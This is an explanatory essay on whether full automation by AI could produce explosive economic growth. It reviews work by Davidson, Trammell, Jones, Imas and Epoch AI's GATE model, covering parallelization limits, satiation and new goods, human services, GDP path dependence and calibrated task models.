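In several growth models that Davidson examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they did. To the extent that the models are right, this supports the view that growth stopped accelerating because families became smaller, and not because ideas became much harder to find. If the difficulty of finding ideas was the cause, restoring the loop might not restore acceleration.

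Davidson put the probability of explosive growth at more than one-third if AI robots could do every task more cheaply than people. He also estimated a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, which made explosive growth by 2100 more than 10% likely. He aimed to show that nobody should confidently rule out such growth, which is a weaker claim than later arguments about the report often suggest.

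### How many researchers can usefully work at once

Under Jones's rule, enough researchers could advance technology by any amount in any period, however short. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds, one after another.

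Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or these tools. If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, Jones's rule still holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

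Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and results. Trammell and Korinek point out that developers could also build larger systems instead of more of them, whereas human intelligence comes in separate brains that communicate slowly. The λ that economists estimate from human research may therefore be too low for machines.

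Trammell accepts that the switch to machines could bring a large one-time gain but doubts that it would remove the ceiling. Copies of one model also share the same blind spots, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. Trammell still thinks an explosion in technology is likely, but argues that past growth rates cannot show when it would come. Researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling rises. They could measure this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time, and seeing at what size extra agents stop helping.

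After full automation, output growth would rise even if technology growth were permanently capped, because better machines can produce new machines faster. The economy in the earlier example saves 25% of output, loses 5% of its machines a year and would grow by 3% a year without better technology. If technology improves by 2% a year, each year's saving adds about 8% to the stock of machines at first and about 14% after 25 years. After subtracting the 5% that wear out, the stock is then growing by about 9% a year. Output is growing by about 11%, because the machines also get 2% better each year. If technology improves by 5% a year instead, output growth reaches about 28% after 25 years. A strict limit on research could therefore keep growth below 30% for a generation, provided that machines start out expensive.

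Experiments also cause delay. Training an AI model partly consists of steps that each need the result of the one before. More chips allow more training runs at once, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or other technical advances. Researchers also could not skip the experiments by trying every possible model at the same time. Trammell calculates that with today's storage, light would need longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure holding every version of a 10-trillion-parameter model.

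Some knowledge also comes only from making and using things, as Trammell and Korinek note. A large population of virtual researchers could run out of useful information if the economy around them grew slowly. This is a strong objection to an explosion driven by software alone, but a weaker one after full automation, because real-world experience would grow with output and the condition for acceleration already ties research effort to output.

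Davidson replies to arguments about bottlenecks in general that people would have huge incentives to remove them, that only one country would need to succeed, and that AI workers could work much faster than humans. Davidson thinks the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth is less than 50%, but admits to having spent very little time on the question.

### Profits, imitation and new products

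A company pays for research because it expects to profit before a rival overtakes it. Models that follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter treat this incentive as the main limit on growth. If automated research made innovations arrive twice as fast, each would earn money for about half as long, and companies would have less reason to invest. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which research has two stages. When AI speeds up one stage, companies that succeed at the other keep their monopolies for less time, and growth falls.

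*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models innovation as combining existing ideas. Automation makes it easier to combine ideas that are far apart, but it also attracts more companies into research and changes how soon newer innovations displace older ones. Companies may then choose less ambitious combinations. Trammell sees a similar problem among AI companies, which spend heavily on better models and then quickly lose their customers to a competitor whose model is better still.

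This limit comes from incentives, so governments could in principle overcome it by funding research themselves. AI systems are also unlikely to leave their employer to found a competitor, which Trammell expects to help innovation. Asked to choose, Trammell considers Jones's account closer to the truth than Schumpeter's. Even if weak incentives held technology growth to a constant rate, output growth would still rise after full automation, as it would with a ceiling on parallel research.

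"Second-wave" growth models offer another reason why more researchers might not speed up growth. Economists developed them in the 1990s, after noticing that research effort had risen greatly while growth had not. In Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*, a larger market leads companies to develop a greater variety of solutions to similar problems. If a country doubles both its researchers and its products, each product has as many researchers as before and improves no faster. Automated researchers might also spread across new products.

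Bloom and colleagues tested this idea by studying products one at a time. If research had merely spread across more products, growth per researcher should have stayed constant within each one. Instead it fell for chips, corn, soybeans and wheat, and in more than 85% of the companies they examined. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a model that fits this finding. In it, each company eventually runs out of ideas and closes, but new companies arrive with technologies that still have room for improvement, so overall growth stays constant. A fall in growth per researcher within products therefore doesn't refute the second-wave view.

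Trammell raises a more fundamental problem in *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026). If spreading research over many products holds growth back, having fewer products would speed it up. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to its early modern level would benefit people as much as a hundredfold rise in consumption. The world is unlikely to have overlooked a gain that large.

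In the models, this conclusion does not follow if extra research on any one product is assumed to soon achieve almost nothing. Trammell calls that assumption empirically questionable and concludes that the growing number of products is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate. If it were, a single owner of many AI researchers could assign them to a few products, and growth might speed up even more easily than in Jones's model.

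### Why growth would peak, and how high

When α is above the threshold, growth in these models is hyperbolic, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Real output cannot become infinite, but Davidson argues that every model applies only within a certain range. A model can correctly describe how growth starts to accelerate even though it must fail later.

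Growth would then peak when something the model leaves out became scarce. One candidate Trammell and Korinek consider is natural resources, whose rising share of income would lower α. With a ratio of 3, acceleration would stop once that share reached one-third. That is far above today's level, so growth could speed up for a long time first. The world might also run out of useful technologies to discover, in which case β would rise without limit and technology would stop improving.

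Trammell no longer infers from Kremer's data that β was already rising. The data suggest that ideas hardly became harder to find over the million years before modern growth. But growth in that period meant supporting more people, whereas modern growth comes mainly from new and better goods, so the two periods are not comparable.

The acceleration condition shows whether growth would speed up, but not how high growth would peak. The same equation is consistent with a peak of 20% or 200%. Its derivation also assumes that capital keeps pace with output, which becomes less realistic as growth speeds up and construction times begin to matter.

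Historical data do not even show how fast growth would accelerate, because they indicate only the ratio of β to λ, not the size of either. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the tenfold rise in research effort described earlier raised technology growth from 1.5% to 15%. A λ of 0.25 and a β of 0.75 fit the past century about equally well. With those values, technology still improves 2.2-fold before growth returns to 1.5%, but growth jumps only to 2.7% and the improvement takes 39 years instead of 20.

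## Theory: whether people want more of the same goods or new ones

Machines that can do all the work, including research, could multiply the output of every existing good, but real GDP might not grow as fast. Statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, which consumers decide. If people keep moving their money towards whatever is still scarce, the fastest-growing goods get little weight, and measured growth can stay modest even as the economy produces far more of everything.

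### More copies or more kinds

If people are content with more copies of the goods they already have, their tastes don't limit growth. When their income doubles, they buy twice as much of everything, so spending shares never change and real GDP grows as fast as machines can multiply. Trammell uses octopuses as a guide to how fast that could be. With enough resources, they can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. A long chain of specialised robot factories might do better, since an octopus egg has to build the whole animal by itself.

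At the other extreme, people soon have enough of any one good and value only new kinds. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines people in the Golden Horde, a Mongol empire, who consume nothing but horses, which they ride, milk and skin. A person with five horses lives better than a person with one, but perhaps no number of horses could match what a middle-class American enjoys today. As the herds multiplied, statisticians would record unlimited growth, but living standards would approach a maximum that only new goods could raise.

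Economists usually describe the taste for new kinds of goods with a "love of variety" formula. If people divide a total quantity X equally among N varieties, the whole bundle is worth

N^(1/(σ−1)) × X

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between varieties, which must be above one. The formula comes from raising the quantity of each variety, X/N, to the power (σ−1)/σ, adding up the N results, and raising the sum to the power σ/(σ−1).

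If σ is 4, the exponent on N is one-third. Doubling the number of varieties while the total quantity stays the same multiplies the bundle's value by 2^(1/3), a gain of 26%. The gain would be 100% if σ were 2 and only 8% if σ were 10, because varieties that replace each other easily add little. Doubling the total quantity while the number of varieties stays the same raises the value by 100% whatever σ is. With σ at 4, for variety alone to raise the value of consumption by 30% a year, the number of varieties would have to grow by about 120% a year.

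This formula has no satiation, since more copies are always worth proportionally more, so it cannot describe the horse economy. It also wrongly implies that rich and poor households spread their spending over goods in the same way. Chai, Kiedaisch and Rohde (2023), in *The Saturation of Household Spending Diversity*, found that British households between 1990 and 2015 spread their spending more widely as income rose, but only up to a point, after which they concentrated on particular categories. Because richer households chose different categories from one another, national spending could keep getting more diverse. National data may therefore exaggerate how much variety any one person wants.

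### Two goods and 14 fast years

Trammell's 2025 post gives a small example in which satiation slows growth after full automation. People consume two goods, in quantities x₁ and x₂, and their satisfaction (utility) is

ln x₁ + x₂

One more unit of good 1 adds 1/x₁ to utility, which halves each time x₁ doubles, while one more unit of good 2 always adds 1. Growth rates in the example compound continuously, and people consume everything they produce.

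At first only good 1 exists, and its output, x₁, grows by 2% a year. When x₁ reaches 1, a new technology automates all production and also makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make. Any further unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so people put all additional output into good 2. Productivity grows by 30% a year for 14 years, and total output reaches e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67 units, of which 1 is good 1 and 66 are good 2. Real GDP grows by 30% a year throughout.

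Productivity in good 1 then starts to grow by 100% a year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. People consume ever more of good 1, but the value of each unit falls exactly as fast as the quantity rises. Total spending on it therefore stays equal to the price of one unit of good 2, or 1/67 of all spending. GDP growth is

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%

That is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP growth would have been 30% for 14 years and 100% after that, but people would have been much worse off.

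Good 1's share stays at 1/67 because of the logarithm. If the growth of good 1 kept speeding up, GDP growth would speed up too, at 1/67 of the pace. But if people could get only so much satisfaction from good 1, its share would shrink towards zero, and GDP growth could fall towards zero even while the output of good 1 accelerated. Trammell guesses that there is such a limit to the satisfaction people can get from today's goods, and that new goods have raised the limit many times before.

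Two features of the example weaken it as a forecast. Productivity in good 2 stops growing just when people are spending almost everything on it, which would be odd in an economy full of automated researchers. By then, GDP has also grown by 30% a year for 14 years, so the example shows how explosive growth might end rather than how the economy could avoid it.

### String quartets and haircuts

The later examples don't depend on a sudden stop. In one from *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), people at first consume only food, and food productivity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by only 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from each good in a day, so as food becomes plentiful, extra food is worth little and spending shifts to quartets. GDP growth is 3% when quartets make up half of spending and 1.4% when they make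 up 90%, and it keeps falling towards 1%. Real GDP is eventually far below what it would have been without quartets, although people are better off with them.

Trammell's August 2026 essay extends this to a long list of possible goods. The quantity of food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, spending shifts towards the newest one, whose quantity grows most slowly, and long-run growth is (5/n)% a year. Growth is therefore 5% with one good but only 0.5% with ten. Each invention makes people better off but lowers growth, so the most prosperous future has the lowest GDP.

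People living in this economy would probably never notice a problem with GDP. Countries with higher GDP would still be more prosperous, because they could buy more of whatever goods existed. Recessions would still be bad years, and later decades would still be richer than earlier ones. GDP fails only when it is used to compare different possible futures, which is how forecasters of growth after automation use it.

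The example assumes that newer goods improve more slowly than older ones, but some improve faster. Computer chips, for instance, have improved much faster than musical performances. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods could still slow growth. First, it spreads research more thinly, as in the second-wave growth models. Second, producers often learn by making things, so they learn slowly while a new good is expensive and they make few copies. Full automation would weaken the argument about research unless the number of products grew as fast as the number of automated researchers.

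### Goods that become free

Satiation can also keep GDP growth constant when the output of every good grows explosively. In another of Trammell's examples, each good becomes cheaper at an accelerating rate until, on a fixed date, it is free and people can have unlimited amounts. By then they have shifted their spending to goods that are still scarce. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, but readers spend their money on new books.

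The mathematics works out neatly. Each good can add at most 1 unit of utility, and consuming x of it adds 1 − e^(−x). A good's price is proportional to the time left before it becomes free, which is i years. Trammell chooses the budget so that people buy only goods with less than a year left, and they buy −ln i units of each. These are the results for four of the goods on sale at any moment:

| Years until free (i) | Units bought | Yearly growth in quantity | Spending, relative to the average good on sale |
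|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 434% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2,171% | 0.18 |

In every row, growth multiplied by relative spending is 400%, so GDP grows by 400% a year forever. Each good's output rises without limit as its date approaches, but by then people are spending almost nothing on it.

The 400% figure comes from an arbitrary assumption that each good takes one year to go from its first sale to being free. If that took a century, the same model would give 4% a year. The example shows that output of each good can accelerate without GDP accelerating, but it doesn't show that GDP growth would stay near its present rate after automation. If automation took goods through the same life cycle ten times faster, GDP growth would be ten times higher.

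Trammell tentatively thinks something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. James Bessen's work on several important types of goods fits this account. A good's share of spending tends to rise while it gets cheaper and people still want much more of it, then fall once they have nearly enough. Goods in the middle of this rise and fall therefore make up most of GDP.

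In the model in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024), a constant number of new goods appears each year, and their prices and quantities change after they arrive. Measured GDP can keep growing at a positive rate even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially. Past growth of 2% a year could therefore reflect a steady stream of new goods. If so, growth after automation would depend on how much faster machines could invent goods and then make them cheap.

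### Why the order of events changes GDP

Suppose people in the string quartet economy lose the ability to perform quartets after many years. They then have only food, in the same amount as if quartets had never existed, but real GDP is lower than it would have been. The quartets slowed GDP growth while people had them, and losing them could only reduce GDP further. Real GDP is what economists call path dependent, meaning that two economies can start and end with the same goods but have different real GDPs because of what happened in between.

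Path dependence disappears if tastes are homothetic, meaning that the share of a budget people spend on each good doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A utility function U that doubles whenever all quantities double can represent such tastes. Prices are proportional to Uᵢ, the utility that one more unit of good i adds, so good i's share of spending is Uᵢxᵢ/U. If gᵢ is the growth rate of good i, chain-weighted growth is

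Σ (Uᵢxᵢ/U) × gᵢ = growth of U

U depends only on what people consume now, so the order in which goods grew makes no difference, and higher real consumption always means higher utility. This also requires that everyone has the same tastes and that those tastes never change.

Real people don't meet these conditions. A starving person spends a far larger share of income on food than a billionaire does. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell describes two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. If people have ordinary tastes, total growth between the two dates could be any figure, depending on the order of events, even with perfect measurement. Anson Ho, the interviewer, compares real GDP to work in physics, which also depends on the route between two states and not only on the states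 themselves.

Better statistics would not solve this problem. When economists say new goods are mismeasured, they usually mean that a good often first goes on sale for less than some people would have paid, and GDP misses their gain. Free software is the extreme case. The GDP-B project tries to measure this gain with surveys that ask how much people would have to be paid to give up particular products. In Trammell's two-good example, GDP misses no such gain, because good 2 is at first just expensive enough that nobody buys any, yet GDP growth still falls to 1.5%.

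Valuing all output at a single year's prices would remove the path dependence but create a worse distortion. In 1949 a transistor cost about $1,000, and manufacturers now make almost 10²¹ a year. At the 1949 price, one year's output would be worth almost a trillion trillion dollars, about ten billion times today's world economy. Valuing output by the cost of buying today's goods also fails, because whichever good improved most slowly would eventually dominate the result.

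### Do new goods matter, or only the shape of tastes?

The two transistor-era alternatives come from the physicist Jess Riedel, who also raised the main objection to Trammell's two-good example. Riedel argued that the slowdown comes from the shape of the utility function and has little to do with automation or invention. If good 2 had always been available, but people didn't want it until they had plenty of good 1, growth would still fall from the growth rate of good 1 towards that of good 2. A burst of automation that made both goods cheaper would not prevent this. If Riedel is right, the past is a reasonable guide, and productivity gains from AI are no more likely than earlier gains to carry people to the point where their tastes slow growth.

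Trammell agreed that this version is an ordinary Baumol effect, but argued that the effect can limit growth even when machines make everything. People who argue that it would limit growth from AI usually have in mind goods that only humans can make, and critics reply that few such goods matter much. Technology that automated all work would also change which goods people could have, so faster productivity growth and a shift in spending could easily arrive together. They would not need to coincide exactly, because a couple of decades of 30% growth would make the economy hundreds of times larger, and the shift could come at any point during that time.

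Riedel objected that, given enough time, people could make at least a little of almost any product without full automation. Slow GDP growth would then require extreme differences between goods, either in how quickly people tire of them or in how quickly their production improves. Trammell answered with the example of goods that become free, in which people value every good in the same way and the output of every good accelerates. This shows that slow growth doesn't require large differences between goods. But GDP growth stays constant in that example only because goods always take the same time to become cheap, and the disagreement is largely about whether automation would shorten that time.

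There is a strong argument that full automation would speed up the invention and adoption of new technology, because robots that worked 100 times faster than people could do in ten years whatever people would have done in a thousand. Trammell sees two gaps in this argument. Limits on how much research can be done in parallel could delay some inventions, and robots might take technology towards many more new goods instead of moving faster along the path people would have taken.

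Trammell thinks the effect is real but not "a very strong reason" to expect slow growth after full automation. In the 2025 discussion, Trammell said it would be surprising if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, and that goods whose output grew faster than average would add to that boost. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell thought it would be "pretty weird" for the effect to hold growth near its current rate indefinitely, but considered a temporary effect plausible. The August 2026 essay gives new goods more weight. It describes them as the bottleneck that stands out most and allows that growth could be even slower than today's, but it still treats something like the octopus's rate of multiplication as a natural central case for a fully automated economy.

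### Services that people want from people

Customers pay for some services partly because a human provides them. Even if a robot could play the violin perfectly, some of the audience would still want a human violinist. Machines cannot take over this work by becoming more capable, so it is an exception to full automation. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls such goods and services the relational sector. It could include far more than performers. For example, machines might do almost everything a doctor does now, but patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis.

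Even a mild taste for human services could come to dominate spending. Trammell gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research nonprofit. If K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services, utility is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of utility, and human services at most 1. L stays fixed because the number of people is limited, while K keeps growing. In the table's scenario, L is 1 and machine-made goods grow by 30% a year.

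| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human services | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 52% | 14% |
| 7 | 85% | 4% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% |

At 30% growth a year, machine-made goods increase tenfold in less than nine years. Growth collapses because people have almost all the machine-made goods they could want and spend nearly everything on services that depend on a fixed supply of human attention. At first, that supply could still grow as people who lost other jobs moved into these services, which would add to growth until most of them had moved.

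Human services would have to make up a very large share of spending to slow growth this much. If they made up 10% of spending and their output never grew, growth would fall from 30% to 27%. For growth to fall to 3%, they would have to make up 90% of spending. Arts, entertainment and recreation now account for 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%, although Imas would also count much of health care, education and hospitality as human services.

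In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that this spending would grow as people got richer. As farming became more productive, its share of American workers fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2%, and spending moved first to manufactured goods and then to services. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

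These figures show that richer people buy more services, but not that they want humans to provide them, since until now they have rarely had a choice. Imas tested this preference more directly in experiments where people bid for art prints that differed in whether AI had helped make them and in how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% but of AI-made prints by only 21%, apparently because buyers thought a machine could always make more. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. But art prints and one coffee chain are too narrow a basis for conclusions about 90% of spending.

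Imas and Trammell discussed the question in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas described a large relational sector as a scenario to explore, not a prediction. Trammell expected human services to remain a small share. He compared the case for a large share to the reasoning of a Mongolian centuries ago who knew only horses, yurts and yogurt. That person might have concluded that people would soon have enough of all three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with countless other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

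Another reason for doubt is that going to a human performance, such as a concert, takes time that people could spend on something else. Forethought argues that once machine-made entertainment is good enough, people might turn down human performances even if they were free, just as few commuters today would travel by slow horse even if the ride were free. Evidence that people will pay more for a human-made object, such as a print, doesn't address this, because looking at a print takes hardly any time.

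Natural beaches, historical artefacts and uncongested travel routes are also in limited supply, and their share of spending could rise for the same reason even if people lost interest in human services. Trammell estimates about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply, including the human touch, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. In most of these cases, a ban on selling the scarce good would make GDP growth explode but leave people worse off.

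### Tastes that would speed growth up

People don't tire of every good as they get more of it, because in a lawsuit, a war or an advertising campaign, the aim is often to have more than the other side. If each side values its share of the total, then doubling everyone's supply halves the value of a unit, and total spending stays the same. Such goods could therefore keep their share of spending while machines multiplied their output. If they took 10% of spending and grew by 100% a year, they would add 10 percentage points to GDP growth. Forethought notes that extra legal work might become useless once both sides had made their best case, while extra weapons might stay valuable if the larger force nearly always won.

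Some people may also always want more output. Riedel's second objection was that growth would stay fast as long as somebody wanted to explore other galaxies or build computers the size of planets. Others might want to live longer or create as many happy beings as possible, and could use any amount of output. Forethought calculates that in principle one such person could come to dominate the economy, because someone who always wants more wealth has more reason to save.

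How soon this happened would depend on how much more people with unlimited wants saved than everyone else. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%. They would own half of everything after nearly 28 years. In the interview with Patel, Imas objected that the rich have usually ended up spending their fortunes, often on libraries and other monuments. Trammell replied that people who only want to accumulate exist, but that so far death, careless heirs and charitable foundations have broken up their fortunes. Longer lives or better-designed trusts could change that.

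Saving affects measured growth because GDP includes new machines as well as consumer goods. If a quarter of spending goes on machines and production of new machines doubles every year, that alone adds 25 percentage points to growth, however quickly people tire of consumer goods. The two-good example leaves out this effect by assuming people consume everything they produce.

People who would gain little from spending more today may still save a great deal if they expect better goods to buy later. Trammell makes this point in a paper described in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). Without the prospect of new goods, people who had enough of everything might stop investing. New goods can therefore raise growth by increasing saving, even if they later lower it by changing what people buy. Economists who consider only today's goods may underestimate how much people will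 save.

### What data could settle it

Different tastes would leave different traces in spending before full automation arrived.

| What people turn to as they get richer | Effect on GDP growth | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of existing goods | Growth keeps up with the machines | Goods keep their share of spending as they become abundant |
| New goods that are slow to improve | Lowers it | The newest goods gain share, but their output grows more slowly than average |
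| New goods that machines can multiply quickly | Raises it | The newest goods gain share, and their output grows faster than average |
| Human services and other fixed supplies | Lowers it, greatly if they take most spending | People pay much more for a human even when a machine does the job as well |
| Winning contests, or wealth for its own sake | Raises it | Spending on contests holds its share as costs fall, and the richest keep saving more |

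Economists have little of this evidence. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that they lack good estimates of how demand for different goods responds to price, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect them. Researchers could offer customers two versions of the same service, one fully automated and one with a single task still done by a human, and see how much more customers would pay for the second. Trammell suggests case studies of how the shares of spending that go to individual goods have risen and fallen.

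Computing shows how quickly the answer can change. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet computing's share of the economy has been shrinking, according to work by Charles Jones that Patel cited. People were running out of valuable uses for computing almost as fast as chips improved. Then AI provided a new use, and by June 2026 renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available and the world had far more computing power.

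A broader test is whether new goods have raised living standards as much as the theory of satiation implies. Trammell and Jones estimate the rise in living standards from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which reflects how much they value the rest of their lives. Lifetime utility grows at the growth rate of that payment, plus the rate of impatience, minus the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, that is 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year, which makes lifetime utility about seven times higher. Another set of estimates gives about five times. The usual calculation, which ignores new goods and assumes that the benefits of more consumption diminish steeply, gives only a doubling.

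The larger gain is consistent with the idea that new goods keep increasing how much people can enjoy, but it depends heavily on the interest rate used. With a rate 4 percentage points above that on short-term US government debt, the estimate would instead show that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even precise estimates would cover only goods that people can already buy. Nobody can yet measure how much people would want a drug that machines have not invented, or how quickly machines could learn to make more of it.

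## Calibrated models: how much the remaining tasks hold growth back

Machines will probably not take over all work at once. For years, and perhaps permanently, people may still do some tasks that machines do badly or only at great cost. Economists study this stage with task models, which they calibrate by choosing numbers that fit past data or expert estimates. Two recent models differ widely on growth before full automation, but in both, growth can become explosive once machines can do everything.

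### A few slow tasks

In a task model, output combines many tasks, and firms assign each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so the scarcest tasks limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is 0.5. Suppose that people do everything at first and that output is 1. Machines then become A times as productive as people at most tasks, while a share s of tasks stays at human speed. Output becomes

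1 / ((1 − s)/A + s)

As A grows, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 1/s. Travel time follows the same formula. If a traveller covers 90% of a route a thousand times faster but still has to walk the last 10%, the trip takes about a tenth as long, and a faster vehicle would hardly shorten it further.

| Share of tasks still at human speed | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Highest possible output |
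|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The last few tasks matter more as machines become more productive. Automating the final 1% of tasks raises output by only 9% if machines are 10 times as productive as people, but doubles it if they are 100 times as productive.

These ceilings assume that the same number of people work on the remaining tasks as before. If everyone whose job disappeared moved into the remaining 10% of tasks, ten times as many people would work on each, and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 100. In general, if a share s of tasks remains, the ceiling would rise from 1/s to 1/s². The higher ceiling is optimistic because it assumes, for example, that a former accountant can rewire houses as well as an electrician.

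The second ceiling helps explain how automation could continue for 150 years without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, s shrinks by 1% a year and 1/s² rises by about 2% a year, which matches the long-run growth rate of income per person in the United States. Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out this kind of balance formally in their 2019 paper. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham summarizes their two main results as follows: gradually automating production is consistent with ordinary growth if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but gradually automating research could make growth explode.

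### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the loop from AI investment to economic growth. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these increase "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. With more effective compute, AI can do more kinds of tasks, and more AI workers can do each one. The extra output then pays for more chips, though expanding too quickly costs extra. An imaginary planner who knows the future chooses all the investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

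GATE's default substitution parameter is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 0.61. With that value, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when it has automated about 50–70%. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who reported these results for Epoch AI, had not expected such fast growth so long before full automation.

They then added three frictions that should slow growth. AI developers received only part of the benefit of their research, so they invested less. Investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. And workers who lost their tasks to AI never moved to other tasks. With all three frictions, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation, the point at which AI could do every task, even if people still did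 some of them.

The 20% figure is for an economy that is automating quickly. By the ceiling formula, infinitely productive machines in 30% of tasks would raise effective labour by 73% at GATE's elasticity, or by about 150% if the displaced workers all moved to other tasks. Growth of 20% a year would exhaust that gain in three to five years, so growth can stay that high only if machines keep taking over more tasks.

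GATE is a poor guide to dates. Its default run shows growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the frictions on developers and investors reduce that share only to about 15%. In an Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, the group's head of data, disagreed with the model mainly about investment. Edelman expects investors to spend roughly ten times what AI currently earns, and expects each further tenfold expansion to take a year longer than the last. Slower investment would slow automation, so this objection also weakens the link between 30% automation and 20% growth.

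GATE leaves out other things that could slow growth, including the time firms take to adopt technology, the robots needed for manual work, and companies with enough market power to restrict supply. It treats the list of tasks as fixed and does not distinguish physical tasks from mental ones. But it also leaves out two things that would raise growth, which are all technological progress outside AI and the possibility that AI improves its own software explosively while the rest of the economy grows slowly.

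Trammell mainly doubts an earlier step in the model, which estimates how many tasks AI can do before full automation. GATE assumes that some amount of computing would be enough to automate everything, then draws a curve from today's AI to that point. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that this curve "seems totally made up". Researchers could eventually replace it with data on which tasks AI took over as models grew, but they have hardly begun to collect any.

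### Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti start from the past. They ask how much US growth came from automation, then use the answer to project future growth. A firm hands a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly doesn't. They therefore write

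TFP growth = baseline + capital share × gap

The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline is people's improvement plus productivity growth from any other source.

Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline for US private business since 1950 from the growth of labour's measured productivity, 2.3% a year. Part of that growth occurs because automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. This part equals the share of human tasks that machines take over each year, 1.7%, divided by one minus the elasticity. With their elasticity of 0.3, it is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4%. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so machines must account for all of the 1.2% yearly growth in TFP. Since capital earns 35% of income, the gap is about (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or 3.6 percentage points a year when they use unrounded figures. For the computer industry they get 9.5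 points.

They also estimate that TFP would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

The weakest part of the method is the 1.7% estimate. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far each was automated in each decade. The estimated automated share rose from about one-third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated gap also changed between drafts, from at least 5 points in every sector in January 2026 to at least 3 in March.

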